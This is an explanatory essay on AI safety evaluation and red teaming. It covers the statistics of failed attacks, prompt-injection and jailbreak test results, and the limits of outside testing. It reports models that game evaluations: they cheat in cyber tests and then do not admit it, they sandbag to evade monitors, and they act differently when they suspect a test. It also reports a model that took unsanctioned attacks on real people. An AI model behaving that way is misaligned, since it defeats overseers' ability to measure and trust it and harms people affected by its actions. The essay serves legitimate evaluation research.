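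UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Canadian institute made a case in July for combining maximum transparency with "selective disclosure". The AAIMES Network post recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, trusted institutions and developers. It asks evaluators to consider what a reader could infer from each detail before sharing it, but sets no limit on how much uplift a disclosure may give attackers.

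## What a test that finds nothing shows

Evaluators' attacks often fail, which leaves them no dangerous detail to withhold. For example, four private organisations attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Such a result is more reassuring the more attempts the testers made and the more closely those attempts resembled what real attackers will do.

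### The arithmetic of failed attacks

The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of success per attempt. A tester who saw no successes can also use this formula to work out how high p could still be. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for large n is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

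If 1,000 attempts all fail, the chance that any one attempt succeeds could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, about 3,000 of a million later attempts by attackers would succeed.

| Failed attempts in the test | Highest plausible success rate | Expected successes in a million later attempts, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 per cent | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent | 3,000 |
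| 100,000 | 0.003 per cent | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 per cent | 1 |

The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above 0.3 per cent, 1,000 failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20. It does not mean that 3,000 attacks are expected to succeed. A tester who began by thinking every value of p equally likely would now estimate p at 1/1,002, or about 0.1 per cent, which implies about 1,000 successes.

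Very strong claims need impractical amounts of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a million attempts had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing any success, a tester would need about 58 million attempts without a success. The calculation also assumes the tester recognises every success. If the judge notices only half of them, the upper limit on the success rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

In the developer's favour, most people ask for nothing harmful, so a million uses of a model include far fewer than a million attacks. Banning suspicious accounts also limits how many attempts one attacker can make.

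### Why attackers can beat the formula

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the 1,000 attempts were 20 techniques, each tried in 50 slightly different wordings. If the wordings of one technique tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 20 independent attempts than to 1,000, and up to 14 per cent of similar techniques could still work.

Attackers also change their approach after a refusal and concentrate on whatever seems weakest, so their chance of success can rise with each attempt. Others can copy a universal jailbreak, so the number of successes in a million later attempts depends heavily on whether one person finds one.

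*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in 2025 in which participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks on 22 models. Every model failed at least once, and more than 60,000 attacks succeeded, or about 3.3 per cent. At that average rate, a tester who made 20 independent attempts would have found no successful attack about half the time. Yet most of the models broke their rules on most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

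Defences have improved since then. Gray Swan, which hosted the competition, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, using 1,810 prompt injections selected from its contests in early 2026. These covered coding, tool use and operating a computer. According to OpenAI, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent, averaged across the behaviours tested, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

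That is a large improvement, but it does not show what happens after the fifteenth attempt. If every behaviour were equally hard to cause, 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts would mean about 0.6 per cent per attempt, and about 45 per cent within 100. If a few behaviours were easy to cause and the rest impossible, the figure would stay at 8.5 per cent however many attempts attackers made. The average could result from either case. The attacks also came from contests held months before Astra's release, so their writers were probably not adapting to Astra's defences.

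Astra did better in OpenAI's own test, resisting 99.79 per cent of GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, about 3 per cent of attackers would succeed within 15 attempts. The gap between the two tests is hard to interpret exactly because they used different attacks and scenarios, but part of it is probably due to Astra's training against GPT-Red.

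For some jailbreak tests, OpenAI uses a measure better suited to persistent attackers. It gives an automated attacker n attempts over several turns of conversation, lets it adjust its strategy, and counts the model as successful only if it resists all n. OpenAI used attackers that played no part in Astra's training. The measure is stricter than the average share of attacks refused, and more useful because it shows readers how quickly the defence weakens as n grows.

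### How long a jailbreak takes

When testers can eventually break every system, the effort they needed is more informative than the fact that they succeeded. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers two years of work on more than 30 systems, and the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. For certain kinds of malicious request, however, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours.

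Several hours of expert work will deter a casual attacker but not a determined group. The improvement was also uneven. AISI found that protection varied between models, and the figure applied to the best-defended ones.

In April 2026, the institute's experts needed six hours to find the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards. That is in the same range as the earlier figure, not a further 40-fold rise. The two results may not be comparable, because effort depends on what the attacker is asking for. In February, AISI had introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation can reduce the human hours an attack needs even if the safeguards are just as strong. A team that didn't know the technique could have spent weeks on the same safeguards and found nothing.

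### Models that suspect a test

Counting failed attempts assumes that the model behaves in a test as it will in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose testers ran 1,000 such trials and saw no misbehaviour. If suspicion completely determined how the model behaved, only the 40 trials without it would show what the model does when it thinks nobody is testing it, and the highest plausible rate of misbehaviour would rise from 0.3 to about 7 per cent. This is pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it would have anyway. But in some of the 40 trials, the model might have suspected a test without writing it down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August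 2026) lists as one limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The most important question is how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. For Anthropic's system card on Mythos 5.2, investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated behavioural audits, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It had in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) says that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, since readers can't correct for a bias without knowing its direction or size. Such effects can also be measured, as Apollo showed when it edited references to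 testing in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3.

A small experiment suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a simulated task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. A tester whose set-up was as easy to recognise would have seen Fable 5.2 take the shortcut only about a fifth as often as it did without that sentence. peralice calls the findings very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and these figures come from one environment.

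Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens good behaviour as evidence much more than bad behaviour, so a developer should be cautious about a good result but can't dismiss a bad one on those grounds. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to recreate a UK AISI cyber test in July in which Mythos 5 had targeted real people. In the simulations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would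 harm real people. The investigators found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

Low scores on dangerous abilities need similar caution. AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", when told to, but that it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. OpenAI later found that Astra could sandbag undetected when pushed to evade its monitors. A monitor's failure to notice sandbagging is therefore weak evidence that none took place, though the finding does not show that Astra hid any ability in its ordinary tests.

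### Cheating in cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described a different problem, cheating, which it defined as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI used a language model to review the reasoning and actions of the models in its cyber tests, none of which had prompted the models to cheat. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time.

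The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates of attempted cheating. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1 per cent (67 of 475 runs), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs. These are minimum figures, because the automated reviewer may have missed some attempts. AISI found no clear link between ability and cheating, and thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

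Undetected cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so in a test of ability it causes false alarms more often than false reassurance. But it can also undermine a negative result. If a model spends a run looking for a leaked answer and fails, testers learn little about whether it could have solved the task honestly, and they should be wary of counting that run towards the sample size. In a test of the model's behaviour, testers would mistake undetected cheating for following the rules.

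Testers can't rely on a model to report its own cheating. When AISI questioned models that had cheated, they did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results on ability, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the results it reports. That assurance also rests on a search that found nothing, so it is only as reliable as the review. Testers with a few days of access may not have time for such a review.

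### Changes between test and release

Even a thorough test applies only to the version that testers attacked, which is why it mattered that UK AISI did not retest GPT-5.5. A late change can make a model safer, for instance by adding a filter, so a difference between the tested and released versions doesn't necessarily mean that the test overstated the model's safety.

Readers have to check which version of a model each result covers. OpenAI ran its automated jailbreak tests on Astra without the filters that customers' requests pass through, whereas Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards enabled. OpenAI also notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those it first released, so the 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol might be for a model that had changed since its launch.

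A developer can change the product without changing the model. On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's system card covering "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. An agent that works continuously may read more untrusted material and have more chances to act on it than a chatbot that answers one question. Developers should repeat at least a sample of earlier attacks when they put a tested model into a new product.

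On September 9, OpenAI expanded a warning in Astra's system card that observing no failures in a test, as happened in its test with a planted hacking target, does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The warning matters because Astra did attack outside targets in UK AISI's simulations.

### The charge of security theatre

In the best-known criticism of red teaming, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research and several exercises by AI companies. The exercises differed widely in their purpose, which was often vaguely stated, in what the testers attacked and in which decisions followed. The researchers concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater", a show of protection with little substance. They acknowledged that companies might be doing effective work in private, and offered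 a list of questions for planning and reporting exercises.

The criticism fairly described what companies had published by then. Outside testers have since found many serious problems that developers had missed, and the developers changed their products as a result. For example, UK AISI and US CAISI reported such problems in ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's filters. Testing done only for show would be unlikely to find them.

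Outside tests can change the assessment of a model, as they did for Claude Mythos 5. In the model's system card, Anthropic judged it more aligned than other developers' models but warned that it sometimes acted recklessly in pursuit of a user's goals. The card also reported the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. A few weeks later, UK AISI ran the cyber test in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The prompt-injection result was probably accurate, but it concerned attacks by outsiders and didn't indicate what the model would do unprompted. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures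 about cyber tests.

These cases support red teaming that finds problems. The 2024 criticism still applies when a company announces that experts red teamed its model and found no serious problems, but doesn't give the number of attempts, the methods or the version tested. Readers can't tell whether the model is robust or the testers made little effort.

It is also harder to show that outside testing makes releases safer overall. No published study appears to compare releases with and without it. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model for which UK AISI had no part in pre-release testing. Comparing it with its predecessor can't settle the question, because it is a single release and the two models also differed in their training. Developers may also seek more outside testing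 for the models that worry them most, which could make tested models look more dangerous than untested ones.

Developers could estimate how many flaws a round of testing misses by using a method from ecology, where researchers work out the size of an animal population from two separate catches. Suppose that one team finds 12 flaws and another, working independently, finds 10, of which 4 are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws, which suggests that it found about a third of all the flaws, so the total would be about 30. The teams have found 18 different flaws between them, so about 12 would remain. The true number is probably higher, because flaws that are hard to find are likely to be missing from both lists.
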